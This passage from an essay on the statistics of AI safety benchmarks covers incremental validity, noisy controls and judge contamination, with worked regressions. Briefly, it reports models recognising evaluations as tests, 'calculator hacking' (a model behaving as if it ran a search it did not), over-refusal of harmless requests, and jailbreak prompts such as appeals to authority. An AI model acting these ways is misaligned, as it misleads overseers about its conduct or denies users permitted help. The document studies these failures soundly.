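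(*r*₂ − *r*₁*r*₁₂)/√(1 − *r*₁₂²).

Adding the new benchmark increases the explained variance by the square of its semipartial correlation with the outcome. Suppose the old benchmark correlates with the outcome at 0.60, so it explains 36% of the variance, and the new one correlates with the outcome at 0.50. If the benchmarks correlate with each other at 0.80, the semipartial correlation is (0.50 − 0.48)/0.60, or 0.03, and the gain is about 0.1 percentage points. If they correlate at 0.30, the semipartial correlation is (0.50 − 0.18)/0.954, or 0.34, and the gain is about 11 percentage points.

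| Correlation between the benchmarks | Semipartial correlation | Gain | Total explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.610 |
| 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.113 | 0.473 |
| 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.053 | 0.413 |
| 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.361 |
| 0.90 | −0.09 | 0.008 | 0.368 |

The new benchmark's correlation with the outcome is 0.50 in every row, so reporting only that figure doesn't show how much the benchmark improves prediction. In the last row, the gain rises slightly because the new benchmark gets a negative weight, which subtracts variation that both benchmarks share but that is unrelated to the outcome. Such a gain is hard to interpret and, when few models are tested, is probably due to chance.

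The order of entry matters because the first predictor is credited with all the variance that both explain. For this reason, Hunsley and Meyer regard entering the old measure first as a stringent test. In the row for 0.80, entering the new benchmark first would credit it with 25% of the variance and leave the old one with a gain of 11%. Hunsley and Meyer advise against stepwise regression, in which software picks the order from the data, because it exploits chance patterns in the sample. They also suggest publishing all the correlations between the variables so that other researchers can recalculate the gain with a different order.

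Adding even a predictor unrelated to the outcome raises the explained variance a little. If the old benchmark explains 36% of the variance in the outcome across 13 models, adding a benchmark with random scores will appear to explain another 5.8% on average. With 53 models, this falls to 1.3%. The example's gain of 0.11 in explained variance would be statistically significant with 53 independent models but not with 13.

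### How large a gain is worthwhile

Hunsley and Meyer found few guidelines on how much a new measure should improve prediction, so they proposed one. In the behavioural sciences, a typical correlation between a predictor and an independently measured outcome is about 0.30. Two unrelated predictors of that strength would together explain 18% of the variance. A third predictor usually overlaps with the first two, so they consider a semipartial correlation of 0.15 to 0.20 a reasonable contribution from it, which means explaining an additional 2% to 4% of the variance.

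They also describe a measure called shared over simple, which is the proportion of a test's predictive power that it shares with the other tests. In their example, test A explains 15% of the variance in an outcome, test B explains 20%, and the two together explain 24%. B's unique contribution is 24 − 15 = 9 points, so it shares the other 11 of its 20 points with A, and its shared over simple is 11/20, or 55%. In the table above, the new benchmark's shared over simple is also 55% when its correlation with the old one is 0.30, and more than 99% when the correlation is 0.80.

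Whether 55% is acceptable depends on what the benchmark costs to run. A small gain may justify a cheap multiple-choice benchmark but may not justify one that needs weeks of expert grading. In personnel selection, researchers can sometimes put a value on the gain. Hunsley and Meyer report that general mental ability tests have a correlation of 0.51 with job performance, and that adding a sample of the actual work raises this to 0.63. Schmidt and Hunter, who calculated these figures, treated the 24% increase as an equal increase in the tests' usefulness to employers. Nobody has a comparable way to convert better prediction into value for AI safety, where a small improvement in predicting a rare catastrophe could be worth more than a large improvement in predicting rude replies.

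### How noise produces false gains

A significant gain in prediction doesn't establish that the new benchmark measures something new. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) explains the problem with a simulation in which both ice cream sales and swimming pool drownings rise on hot days. Across 120 simulated days, sales and drownings had a correlation of 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02, as it should.

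They then replaced the thermometer with people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40. Controlling for these ratings reduced the correlation only to 0.33, which was still highly significant. A naive researcher would conclude that ice cream sales help predict drownings even after allowing for heat. When Westfall and Yarkoni repeated the simulation 10,000 times, this false result appeared 92% of the time.

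A noisy existing benchmark has the same problem as the heat ratings. Controlling for it leaves some of the construct's influence in the data, and a duplicate benchmark correlates with what remains. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated how often a test with a nominal error rate of 5% would falsely indicate a gain. The second column gives the control variable's true correlation with both the predictor and the outcome.

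| Observations | Correlation | False positives, reliability 0.4 | False positives, reliability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.6 | 12% | 7% |
| 120 | 0.5 | 20% | 9% |
| 300 | 0.4 | 19% | 9% |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 48% | 16% |
| 30,000 | 0.2 | 76% | 25% |

The rate for 120 observations is far below 92% because the confounding is weaker. It would create a correlation of only 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5) between the predictor and the outcome, compared with 0.49 in the ice cream data.

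Larger samples make the problem worse, because the leftover influence of the construct is a real correlation and more data makes it easier to detect. The error rate usually peaks when reliability is between 0.3 and 0.7, since very unreliable measures rarely produce significant results and the control works when measures are very reliable.

Two related arguments fail for similar reasons. Two measures can reflect the same construct even if each predicts the outcome after controlling for the other. If both measure a single construct with a reliability of 0.8, and that construct correlates with the outcome at 0.5, inferring different constructs from this result gives the wrong answer more than 65% of the time with 300 observations. Similarly, a new measure isn't necessarily better because it is significant in a joint regression and the old one isn't. The error rate of this inference can reach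 50% to 65%, mainly because comparing significance doesn't directly test the difference between the two measures.

#### A duplicate benchmark that passes the test

Suppose an existing refusal benchmark and a new one measure exactly the same tendency, each with a reliability of 0.7, and the tendency correlates with the outcome at 0.6. Noise reduces each benchmark's correlation with the outcome to 0.6 × √0.7, or 0.50. The two benchmarks correlate with each other at 0.7. The semipartial correlation of the new one is therefore

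(0.50 − 0.50 × 0.7)/√(1 − 0.49) = 0.21.

A semipartial correlation of this size is clearly significant with 134 independent models (*t* = 2.9) but not with 26 (*t* = 1.2). The duplicate improves prediction as a second bathroom scale would, but the significant result doesn't mean that it measures a different tendency.

Hunsley and Meyer's guideline for effect size doesn't solve this problem either. A third duplicate of the same quality would have a semipartial correlation of 0.14, just below what they consider reasonable for a third predictor.

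A simple check is to correct all three correlations for noise before using the formula, as Sechrest suggested. For the duplicate, the corrected correlation between the benchmarks is 0.7/0.7 = 1, so the duplicate adds nothing to the prediction. If the two benchmarks had correlated at only 0.5, with everything else as before, the uncorrected gain would be about 0.08. After correction, the benchmarks correlate at 0.71 and each correlates with the outcome at 0.6, so the gain is about 0.06. Most of the gain remains, so noise is a poor explanation for it.

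#### Structural equation models

Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which carry out this correction and the regression together. One part of the model estimates the constructs from the scores, as in factor analysis, and the other predicts the outcome from those constructs. The uncertainty about the noise carries over into the result, so an unreliable control variable widens the intervals, whereas in ordinary regression it makes false gains more likely.

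The researchers tried both methods on data from 604 people who had completed two personality questionnaires and reported how often they did various things. They grouped these activities into 60 types of behaviour. Psychologists think the two questionnaires measure the same traits of extraversion, conscientiousness and openness. Ordinary regression nevertheless found many behaviours that the two questionnaires' scores for the same trait seemed to predict independently of each other, while the structural equation models found almost none.

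The method needs several measures of each construct, preferably benchmarks with different scorers rather than groups of items from one benchmark. An author with only one score per construct can assume a reliability for it, and Westfall and Yarkoni advise trying a range of values. In their data, the two questionnaires' agreeableness scales both predicted illegal drug use only if their reliabilities were at least 0.92. The estimated reliabilities were 0.73 and 0.79, so the data didn't support the claim that both scales contribute to the prediction.

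The method also needs large samples. The table shows roughly how many observations give an 80% chance of detecting a real contribution when the new measure has no noise but overlaps strongly with the control.

| True partial correlation | Control reliability 1.0 | Control reliability 0.8 | Control reliability 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80 | 180 | 1,200 |
| 0.2 | 200 | 400 | 2,300 |
| 0.1 | 800 | 1,600 | Tens of thousands |

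Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had complete scores for 134 models. That would be too few even for a partial correlation of 0.3 and a control with a reliability of 0.8, and the models aren't all independent. Far fewer observations are needed when the new benchmark overlaps only weakly with the existing suite. With an overlap of 0.3 instead of 0.7, about 110 are enough for a partial correlation of 0.3, even if the control's reliability is only 0.4.

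In *Problems with "incremental validity"*, Andrew Gelman agrees that the problem is serious and accepts models with unobserved constructs. But he thinks structural equation models often make things worse, because fitting them means trying to separate influences that the data can't separate. Yarkoni replied that he isn't a fan of how researchers use them either, and that the important thing is to model the construct and not just its measurement. Gelman's caution seems justified for benchmarks, because an honest analysis of a few dozen related AI models will often be inconclusive.

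### Choosing the outcome

All of this assumes the researcher has an outcome worth predicting. Psychologists call the difficulty of finding one the criterion problem, and Hunsley and Meyer say clinical psychology had made little progress on it by 2003. Finding such an outcome is probably the hardest step for AI safety. Gautam and colleagues point out that just because a benchmark exists doesn't mean it supports a claim about deployment.

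**Expert red-team findings.** Experts who try to make a model misbehave can find failures that no benchmark covers. But the number of failures they find depends on their skill, time and access, which usually vary between developers. To use the findings as an outcome, a researcher would need the same experts to spend the same number of hours on each model without seeing its benchmark scores.

Experts can also grade conversations that someone else has collected, although their grades are noisy. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), 27 clinicians gave 488 ratings of individual chatbot replies in mental health conversations, which correlated at only 0.49 with a judge model's ratings. A psychiatrist's ratings of whole conversations agreed better with the judge model's, with an intraclass correlation (a measure of absolute agreement) of 0.73. Averaging several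 experts' ratings over many conversations would give a less noisy outcome measure, and Hunsley and Meyer recommend this for any noisy criterion.

**Incidents in use.** Real incidents are closest to what people care about, but raw counts are misleading. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) discusses self-driving cars, for which companies report crashes and each time the automated system disengages. A low count doesn't show that a system is safer, because the count also depends on driving conditions. Counts also depend on how much a system is used. A chatbot with 200 incidents in a billion conversations has a lower incident rate than one with 50 in 100 million.

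Yu and colleagues add that some harmful requests are far more common than others. A 1% failure rate leads to far fewer harmful replies on a rare type of request than on a common one. A benchmark with equal numbers of items for each harm could therefore poorly predict the total number of incidents even if it measured every failure rate perfectly.

Serious failures are also rare, which makes their measured rates noisy. If extremist content appears in 4.6 of every 100,000 replies, a sample of 100,000 replies will contain about five cases, give or take two. Two models with identical true rates could easily produce three and seven cases in samples of that size.

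Later reports of people using a model for fraud or cyberattacks depend heavily on how hard the developer looks for misuse and how much it publishes, so a careful developer may report more misuse than a careless one. Benchmark scores can also change the outcome. If a poor score leads a developer to add monitoring, misuse may fall, and the benchmark will then look like a bad predictor because the developer acted on it.

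Behaviour in realistic agent tasks seems the most practical outcome for comparing dozens of models. A researcher can give every model the same tasks, and a program can check some outcomes without a judge, such as whether the agent deleted a file or sent money. The main weakness is that a model may still recognize a realistic task as a test. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts of its own work as real use or evaluation. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts in each group of ordinary evaluations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of those from real use. Test recognition can therefore inflate the correlation between a benchmark and the agent tasks, as it can between two benchmarks.

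Williams and colleagues at OpenAI reduced this problem by reusing real conversations. They kept the start of each conversation and had a new model write the next reply. For coding agents, another model simulated the results of the agent's tool calls. When the simulating model had access to the original conversation, the code and records of past tool calls, its results were realistic enough that a GPT-5.4 model asked to pick out the real transcript chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time. Without that access, GPT-5.4 chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time.

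Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's logs, but they can do something similar with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. When Williams and colleagues used it to predict which of two GPT-5 models would misbehave more in real use, they were right 63.9% of the time. This is only moderately better than guessing, but anyone can apply the method to models from many developers.

#### Criterion contamination

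Criterion contamination occurs when the scores under test influence the outcome they are supposed to predict. In Hunsley and Meyer's example, a researcher uses intelligence test scores to predict teachers' ratings of intelligence, but the teachers have already seen the scores. A related error occurs when one source supplies both the predictor and the outcome. If psychiatrists diagnose adolescents by interviewing their parents, a questionnaire for parents will predict the diagnoses better than one for teachers, partly because the parents supplied the information for both the questionnaire and the diagnoses.

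*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) describes a case with language models in which researchers predicted people's depression scores from transcripts of two interviews, a life-history interview and the one clinicians had used to assign the scores. The interview used for scoring gave better predictions, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers predicted scores on a separate questionnaire that the participants had filled in themselves.

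In AI safety, contamination can easily arise because the same judge model scores the benchmark and the outcome. Suppose an existing multiple-choice benchmark, a new judge-scored benchmark and the outcome all measure the same construct, which accounts for 50% of the variation in each. The judge's own tendencies account for another 30% of the variation in the new benchmark and in the outcome. The old benchmark correlates with both at 0.50, while the new benchmark and the outcome correlate at 0.80. The gain from adding the new benchmark is

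((0.80 − 0.25)/√0.75)² = 0.40.

If a judge with unrelated tendencies had scored the outcome, the new benchmark would correlate with it at 0.50 and the gain would be 0.08. The shared judge therefore makes the gain about five times as large. Even the 0.08 comes from the old benchmark's imperfections, not from a new construct.

Using a different judge model helps less than one might expect, because judge models tend to make the same mistakes. In *XL-SafetyBench*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people and judge models label 500 replies to jailbreak prompts. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the human labels at a kappa of 0.59 and Qwen3.5 at 0.69. If the two models' errors had been unrelated, their kappa with each other would have been about 0.4 (0.59 × 0.69), but it was 0.84. Some of the apparent shared errors may be mistakes in the human labels, since only one person labeled each reply. Still,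 it is safest to use an outcome that a program can check, or to have people grade at least a sample of it.

### What researchers have tried

A non-exhaustive search of recent preprints found no study that predicts the behaviour of many deployed models from several safety benchmarks. The closest studies either predict scores on one benchmark from scores on others, use a single test for each construct, or cover a single developer.

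#### Predicting benchmark scores

XL-SafetyBench, which Choi and colleagues published in May 2026, tests resistance to jailbreaks and awareness of cultural taboos in ten countries, each with its own language. To check whether general language ability explains the scores, the team gave ten leading models 500 questions from Global-MMLU, a multilingual knowledge test, in each language. Across the 100 combinations of model and language, knowledge scores correlated at −0.47 with jailbreak success rate and at 0.84 with cultural awareness. After the team removed each model's and each language's average, these correlations shrank to −0.03 and 0.23.

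They then ran a hierarchical regression that first predicted the safety scores from the model's identity and its knowledge score in the same language. Adding the language as a predictor raised the explained variance by 0.034 for jailbreaks and 0.091 for cultural awareness. Both gains were highly significant, although the 100 combinations come from only ten models.

The regression has the right form for a test of incremental validity, but its outcome is the benchmark's own score, so it doesn't show that XL-SafetyBench predicts anything else. It does show that safety varies between languages in ways that general knowledge doesn't explain, which is a good reason to test models in several languages. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that these differences could come from the countries rather than the languages.

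*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) adapted Sechrest's idea to benchmarks without an outside outcome. Zhu used the scores of 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks, four of which imitate paid work. Zhu predicted each of these four from the other 11 benchmarks, reducing the 11 first to one general factor and then to three. With linear methods, using three factors instead of one lowered the squared prediction error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), or roughly 4% of a benchmark's variance, but the result reversed with methods based on decision trees. Three factors also predicted the other eight benchmarks better with linear methods, so the improvement isn't specific to the benchmarks that imitate paid work.

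Zhu's factor analysis of the same data found no separate economic factor, so factor analysis alone would have missed the small improvement in prediction. Zhu's procedure is also a good example for safety researchers. Zhu fixed the hypotheses and thresholds before the analysis and recalculated the factors without the held-out models in each round of testing, so that fitting noise in the test data could not improve the predictions. If the data include several settings of one model, the researcher should also hold them out together.

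#### Predicting behaviour from psychological tests

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, used an outcome outside the tests. They gave 17 models three questionnaires that psychologists use to measure sexism, racism and moral values in people. They then gave the models everyday tasks:

- To measure sexism, the models wrote reference letters for 24 men and 24 women of matching ages and occupations, and the team compared how often stereotyped words appeared.
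- To measure racism, the models recommended neighbourhoods to users who described themselves as white or black, and the team compared how prosperous the neighbourhoods were.
- To measure moral values, the models gave advice on dilemmas, and GPT-4o judged which value the advice supported.

Scores on the questionnaires correlated with one another roughly as they do in people. Sexism and racism scores, for example, correlated at 0.47. But the scores didn't predict behaviour across the 16 models that could do the tasks. Their correlations with behaviour were weakly positive or negative. For sexism and racism they were negative, so models that gave less prejudiced answers on the questionnaires tended to behave in a more biased way. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt questions about women or black people may trigger safety training that a request for a reference letter doesn't.

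This is a warning that convergent validity can't replace a test of prediction. The negative correlations are less certain, because a correlation across 16 models must reach about ±0.5 to be statistically significant and the study used only one task for each construct.

The measure of sexism in the letters is also flawed, because its list of "communal" words, which count as stereotypically female, includes "her" and "him" but not "his". Two letters that are identical except that one says "her work" and the other says "his work" would therefore count as stereotyped. Differences between models could partly reflect how often they use pronouns.

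#### Predicting misbehaviour in deployment

Williams and colleagues come closest to the test needed here. They forecast how often new ChatGPT models would misbehave and compared the forecasts with what happened after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series models and tracked 20 types of misbehaviour. They also compared their new simulation method with an existing evaluation called Challenging Prompts, which uses real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave.

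For nine types of forbidden content, they checked whether each method had predicted the direction of change from one model to the next. Of the 13 changes by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted 12 correctly and Challenging Prompts predicted seven. Three of the six that Challenging Prompts missed concerned extremist content, where it had recorded no failures for any model and so predicted no change. Excluding extremist content, the simulation was right on nine of ten changes and Challenging Prompts on seven.

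For GPT-5.4, the team also compared the simulation with a simpler baseline, which assumed that each type of misbehaviour would be as common as with the previous model. This baseline was harder to beat. The simulation did better on 11 of 20 types, but the overall difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.66). Its worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

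The published rates allow a small hierarchical regression. They cover nine types of forbidden content and three releases, which gives 27 pairs of forecasts and outcomes. After converting the rates to logarithms, the previous model's rate correlates with the new model's actual rate at about 0.83, the simulation's forecast correlates with it at about 0.89, and the two predictors correlate with each other at about 0.88. The semipartial correlation of the simulation is

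(0.89 − 0.83 × 0.88)/√(1 − 0.88²) = 0.34.

With unrounded correlations it is 0.35. The previous rate alone explains about 69% of the variance, and adding the simulation raises this by 12 percentage points, to 81%. If we leave out extremism, which was so rare that its rates are unreliable, the gain falls to about 7 percentage points.

This result is more favourable to the simulation than the team's own test, but the two aren't directly comparable. The team tested only GPT-5.4, included the other 11 types of misbehaviour and used the forecasts without adjustment, while the regression uses the weights that best fit the outcomes already observed. The 27 pairs are also far from independent.

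GPT-5 graders labeled the simulated replies and the real ones from both models, so any consistent grading error would raise both predictors' correlations with the outcome, though it is less likely to explain the difference between the two correlations. A more basic limit is that the regression compares types of misbehaviour within one developer's models. It suggests that the simulation helps forecast which problems will be common in the next ChatGPT model, but can't show whether a safety benchmark would help anyone choose between models from different developers.

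## Cases of benchmarks that added information and benchmarks that only re-ranked models

Two noisy measures of the same construct will rank similar models differently. Before treating a new benchmark's different ranking as evidence that it measures something new, an author needs to know how much difference to expect from noise alone.

### How many swaps to expect by chance

Suppose two benchmarks measure exactly the same construct and each has a reliability of 0.76, like the 200-item example earlier. Their scores then correlate at 0.76. If the scores follow a bell curve, the two benchmarks will put this share of model pairs in opposite orders, on average:

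arccos(*r*)/π,

where *r* is the correlation between the benchmarks and arccos(*r*) is the angle, in radians, whose cosine is *r*. The formula works because the gap between two models on one benchmark also correlates at *r* with the gap on the other, and a pair swaps when the two gaps have opposite signs. For 0.76, the angle is 0.707 and the share is 22.5%. Thirteen models form 78 pairs, so we should expect about 18 swaps.

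| Correlation | Share of pairs that swap | Swaps among 13 models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 33% | 26 |
| 0.76 | 23% | 18 |
| 0.90 | 14% | 11 |
| 0.95 | 10% | 8 |
| 0.99 | 5% | 4 |

The number of swaps also varies a lot by chance. With 13 independent models and a correlation of 0.76, its standard deviation is about 6, so anything from 6 to 29 would be unsurprising.

Before calling a new ranking a discovery, an author should therefore compare the observed swaps with the number that noise alone would produce. If the two reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.7, benchmarks of the same construct should correlate at √(0.8 × 0.7), or about 0.75, which again gives about 18 swaps. Noise could therefore account for a result of 20. The number of swaps between two existing benchmarks of the construct is a second baseline.

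### HarmBench and SORRY-Bench

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench (2024) both test whether models refuse harmful requests, but HarmBench was meant as a standard framework for automated red teaming, in which software searches for prompts that make a model misbehave. SORRY-Bench was meant to evaluate refusal more systematically, with equal numbers of requests on each of 44 unsafe topics.

The two benchmarks' total scores rank models in much the same way. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 between models' estimated levels on the two. By the formula above, roughly 1,340 of the 8,911 pairs among their 134 models, or about 15%, would swap order. If each benchmark's reliability were 0.95, which is plausible for several hundred items and such varied models, noise alone would swap about 900 pairs. Correcting for that noise would raise the correlation to 0.94. Someone who already has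 one set of scores therefore learns little from the other about which models refuse more, although the benchmarks aren't exact duplicates.

In the same study, ten adaptively chosen items (picked one at a time to suit the model being tested) were enough to reproduce the full rankings of both HarmBench and SORRY-Bench at 0.92 to 0.94. All 438 SORRY-Bench items together therefore predict a model's HarmBench level slightly less well than ten of HarmBench's own items do. The comparison somewhat favours the ten items, since they are part of the benchmark they predict.

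The 0.89 correlation may overstate how interchangeable the benchmarks are. Judge models score both, which could add some shared error. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used 296 HarmBench items, about 100 fewer than Stewart and colleagues, and seem to have left out the copyright requests, which behave differently from the rest. The correlation would also be lower among similar models, falling to about 0.62 if their levels had only 0.4 times the original spread.

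SORRY-Bench's even coverage of topics is still an advantage, because a total score can't show that a model refuses requests about weapons but helps with fraud. Topic scores like these still need to be checked against other benchmarks, since most categories of harm failed that check in the study that used each of five scorers on each of five sets of prompts.

### AIR-BENCH Live

A benchmark's ranking of models can also change when its developers update it. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) is a successor to AIR 2024, the benchmark based on government regulations and company policies. Language models rewrote all the old prompts to sound more natural and wrote prompts for 21 new risk categories, bringing the total to 335 categories. Half of the prompts in the evaluation begin with an appeal to authority, a simple jailbreak.

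The paper reports that the new prompts are harder, lowering scores by an average of 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. That average doesn't show whether the new prompts rank models differently, but the published scores do. The same judge model scored 14 models on the old and new prompts in English, so a change of judge can't explain differences between the two sets of scores.

Two of the 14 models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored a perfect 1.00 on both versions. On the new benchmark, a filter blocked every prompt before it reached either model, so their scores there reflect the filter. The table shows the other 12 models.

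| Model | AIR 2024 | AIR-BENCH Live |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.90 (1st) | 0.91 (1st) |
| Kimi K2 | 0.81 (2nd) | 0.62 (7th) |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.74 (3rd) | 0.72 (2nd) |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.73 (4th) | 0.67 (3rd) |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.70 (5th) | 0.61 (8th) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.69 (6th) | 0.49 (10th) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.68 (7th) | 0.63 (6th) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.67 (8th) | 0.65 (4th) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 (9th) | 0.64 (5th) |
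| DeepSeek R1 | 0.59 (10th) | 0.45 (11th) |
| GPT-4o | 0.58 (11th) | 0.56 (9th) |
| Mistral Large | 0.30 (12th) | 0.20 (12th) |

The rank correlation is 0.69. Including the two blocked models would have raised it to 0.80. The two benchmarks rank 15 of the 66 pairs of models (23%) in opposite orders, which is the share we would expect if both measured the same construct with a reliability of 0.76.

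These benchmarks are too reliable for us to conclude that the swaps are noise, though. The arccosine formula is also a poor guide here because the scores don't follow a bell curve. Mistral Large and Claude Haiku are far from the rest, and most of the others are close together. Adding up the chance of a swap for each pair is a better method.

A score averaged over 670 prompts has a standard error of about 0.02, and the difference between two models' scores has a standard error of about 0.027. If two models truly differ by 0.02, one set of prompts ranks them correctly 77% of the time, and two sets would order the models differently 35% of the time (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). For a true difference of 0.10, that probability is close to zero. If the new scores are taken as the true ones and the old scores are assumed to be equally precise, chance alone would swap the order of about five of the 66 pairs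 on average.

Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.2 are involved in nine of the 15. Both scores fell by about 0.20, far more than sampling noise would explain. The new categories can't be the main cause. They make up only 6% of the benchmark, so even if Kimi K2 had complied with every request in them, its score would have fallen by only about 0.05. These two models probably refused many of the old prompts because of the wording.

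This is new information about two models, even though both versions are meant to measure the same construct. According to the paper, the largest drops were among the most compliant models, but Kimi K2 had the second-highest score of the 12 on the old prompts. The English results don't separate the effects of the natural wording and the appeal to authority. Testing Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.2 on a third set of prompts, written by a different model, would show whether the change is specific to this rewrite.

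### Refusal and over-refusal

Models that refuse more harmful requests tend to do worse on over-refusal benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that OR-Bench-Hard, an over-refusal benchmark, correlates with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench at −0.67 to −0.77. Desai and colleagues found a weaker average correlation of −0.42 between refusal and over-refusal benchmarks. The correlation was −0.51 among older models and −0.30 among newer ones, but with about 27 models in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance.

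As with WMDP and capability, a negative correlation is as useful for prediction as a positive one of the same size. A correlation of −0.72 means that refusal scores explain 52% of the variation in over-refusal scores. If over-refusal scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, predictions based on refusal will typically be off by about 14 points. Some of this error will be noise, but an error that large matters to someone choosing a model.

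The two scores together can also distinguish a model that refuses many harmful requests because it recognises harm well from one that refuses almost anything suspicious. Neither score can do this alone. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, combines the scores by converting the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless requests refused into positions on a bell curve, then subtracting the second from the first. The result, *d*′, measures how well the model tells the two kinds of request apart.

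| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 40% | 1.0 |
| B | 70% | 70% | 1.0 |
| C | 90% | 80% | 2.1 |

Models A and B distinguish harmful from harmless requests about equally well, but A refuses more of both. C refuses harmful requests as often as A and is much better at distinguishing them from harmless ones, but the two would score about the same on a benchmark that only measures refusals of harmful requests.

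#### Did the item-level test reverse the scores?

In Desai and colleagues' item-level test, treating refusal and over-refusal as separate traits improved predictions more than separating any other pair of constructs, raising AUC by 0.062. But in this test, exact opposites also appear to need two traits unless one set of scores is reversed first. Desai and colleagues describe reversing scores for privacy and unsafe behaviour, but not for over-refusal, so the gain could reflect either a second trait or the same trait measured backwards. They published their data, so anyone could repeat the test with reversed scores.

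Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' method allows negative loadings, so it doesn't have this problem. In their one-dimensional item-level analysis, HarmBench loaded at 0.92, SORRY-Bench at 0.90 and OR-Bench-Hard at −0.64. The shared dimension explains about 41% of the variance in OR-Bench-Hard (0.64²), so that benchmark may also measure something else.

Over-refusal benchmarks also don't seem to measure general ability. Desai and colleagues' relabelling statistic for OR-Bench was between −0.62 and −0.52 for reasoning, knowledge and comprehension, so OR-Bench is much closer to other over-refusal benchmarks than to tests of those abilities. They didn't test refusal as the alternative label, which would have been a harder comparison. Ai2 found that scores on the harmless prompts in WildJailbreak, which also includes harmful ones, were more closely related to general reasoning than scores on the harmful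 prompts were. This makes sense if a model has to understand a request to recognise that it is harmless.

Over-refusal benchmarks are probably the clearest case here of benchmarks that added information. Their scores overlap heavily with refusal scores, but an evaluator without over-refusal scores would mistake indiscriminate refusal for safety.

### BBQ

Three studies with different models and methods found that some or all of BBQ's accuracy scores follow general ability.

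| Study | BBQ score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Accuracy when the text settles the answer | Correlates at 0.77 with capability |
| Ren and colleagues | Score when the text doesn't settle it | Correlates at −0.37 with capability |
| Desai and colleagues | Accuracy averaged over both | Closer to reasoning than to bias, by 0.15 |
| Ai2 | Overall score | Correlates at 0.85 with reasoning and −0.06 with safety |

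Desai and colleagues' relabelling result is stronger evidence than their similar result for DecodingTrust-Fair. They chose reasoning as the alternative because other researchers' earlier factor analysis had pointed to it, not because of a pattern in their own data. The difference had a 95% interval of 0.07 to 0.23 and appeared among both older models (0.12) and newer ones (0.18).

The 0.85 is slightly inflated because BBQ's own questions helped define the reasoning dimension. The −0.06 isn't affected in the same way and is effectively zero.

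#### Which part of the benchmark?

BBQ has two kinds of item. In ambiguous items, like the one about the doctor's two patients, the right answer is that the question can't be answered. Disambiguated items add a sentence that settles the answer, so a model can get them right by reading carefully. Ren and colleagues point out that BBQ's developers included the disambiguated items only as a contrast to the ambiguous ones, and criticise Google DeepMind for reporting them as a safety measure.

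In the sample of 26 chat models, BBQ looks like an ability test only when scored on its disambiguated half. The 95% interval for that half's correlation with capability runs from 0.54 to 0.89. The interval for the ambiguous half runs from −0.66 to 0.02, so its correlation is either negative or close to zero.

If scores on the two halves have equal spreads and are related to each other only through capability, their average correlates with capability at (0.77 − 0.37)/√(2 − 2 × 0.77 × 0.37), or about 0.33. Ren and colleagues would classify that correlation as low, although half of the benchmark closely follows capability.

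Desai and colleagues averaged the ambiguous and disambiguated halves and found that the result was still closely related to reasoning. One possible reason is that the ambiguous half now follows ability too. When they scored items about gender and race separately, the disambiguated ones were saturated, with the best model less than 5 points ahead of the median, so most of the remaining differences among the better models on those topics must come from the ambiguous items. They point out that a model that names someone in an ambiguous item may be biased or may have reasoned badly.

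We can separate these explanations by looking at the pattern of errors, but not by accuracy alone. Suppose two models each get 80 of 100 ambiguous items right. If 18 of the first model's 20 errors match the stereotype, but only 10 of the second's do, only the first shows a clear bias. BBQ has a separate bias score for this purpose, although developers usually report accuracy. Desai and colleagues checked 11 major model releases from April 2025 to March 2026 and found that three included BBQ accuracy. The GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 releases included no other bias benchmark.

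### TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA asks questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. Ren and colleagues found that scores on its multiple-choice version correlate with capability at 0.81 across chat models and 0.70 across base models. They concluded that it mostly measures accuracy, but two other analyses found that it measures something distinct.

In *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, Federiakin (2025) analysed 3,792 models from a public leaderboard with six benchmarks. TruthfulQA had a loading of 0.65 on the general factor, and 57.5% of its variance was unexplained, the largest share among the six. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer formed a separate factor that was almost unrelated to refusal strictness (a correlation of 0.01). The studies differ in format, scorer and choice of models, and any of these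 could explain the conflict.

#### Format

Question format can't explain the difference between Ren and colleagues' result and Federiakin's, because both used multiple choice. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used free answers, so format could have affected their result. Gringras found that average scores rose 5.7 points without answer options, but this doesn't settle the question because a change in average scores doesn't show whether the rankings changed.

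#### Scorer and noise

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues scored answers with BLEURT-20, which measures how similar an answer is to reference answers. A truthful answer with unusual wording could fail, so the scores may partly reflect style.

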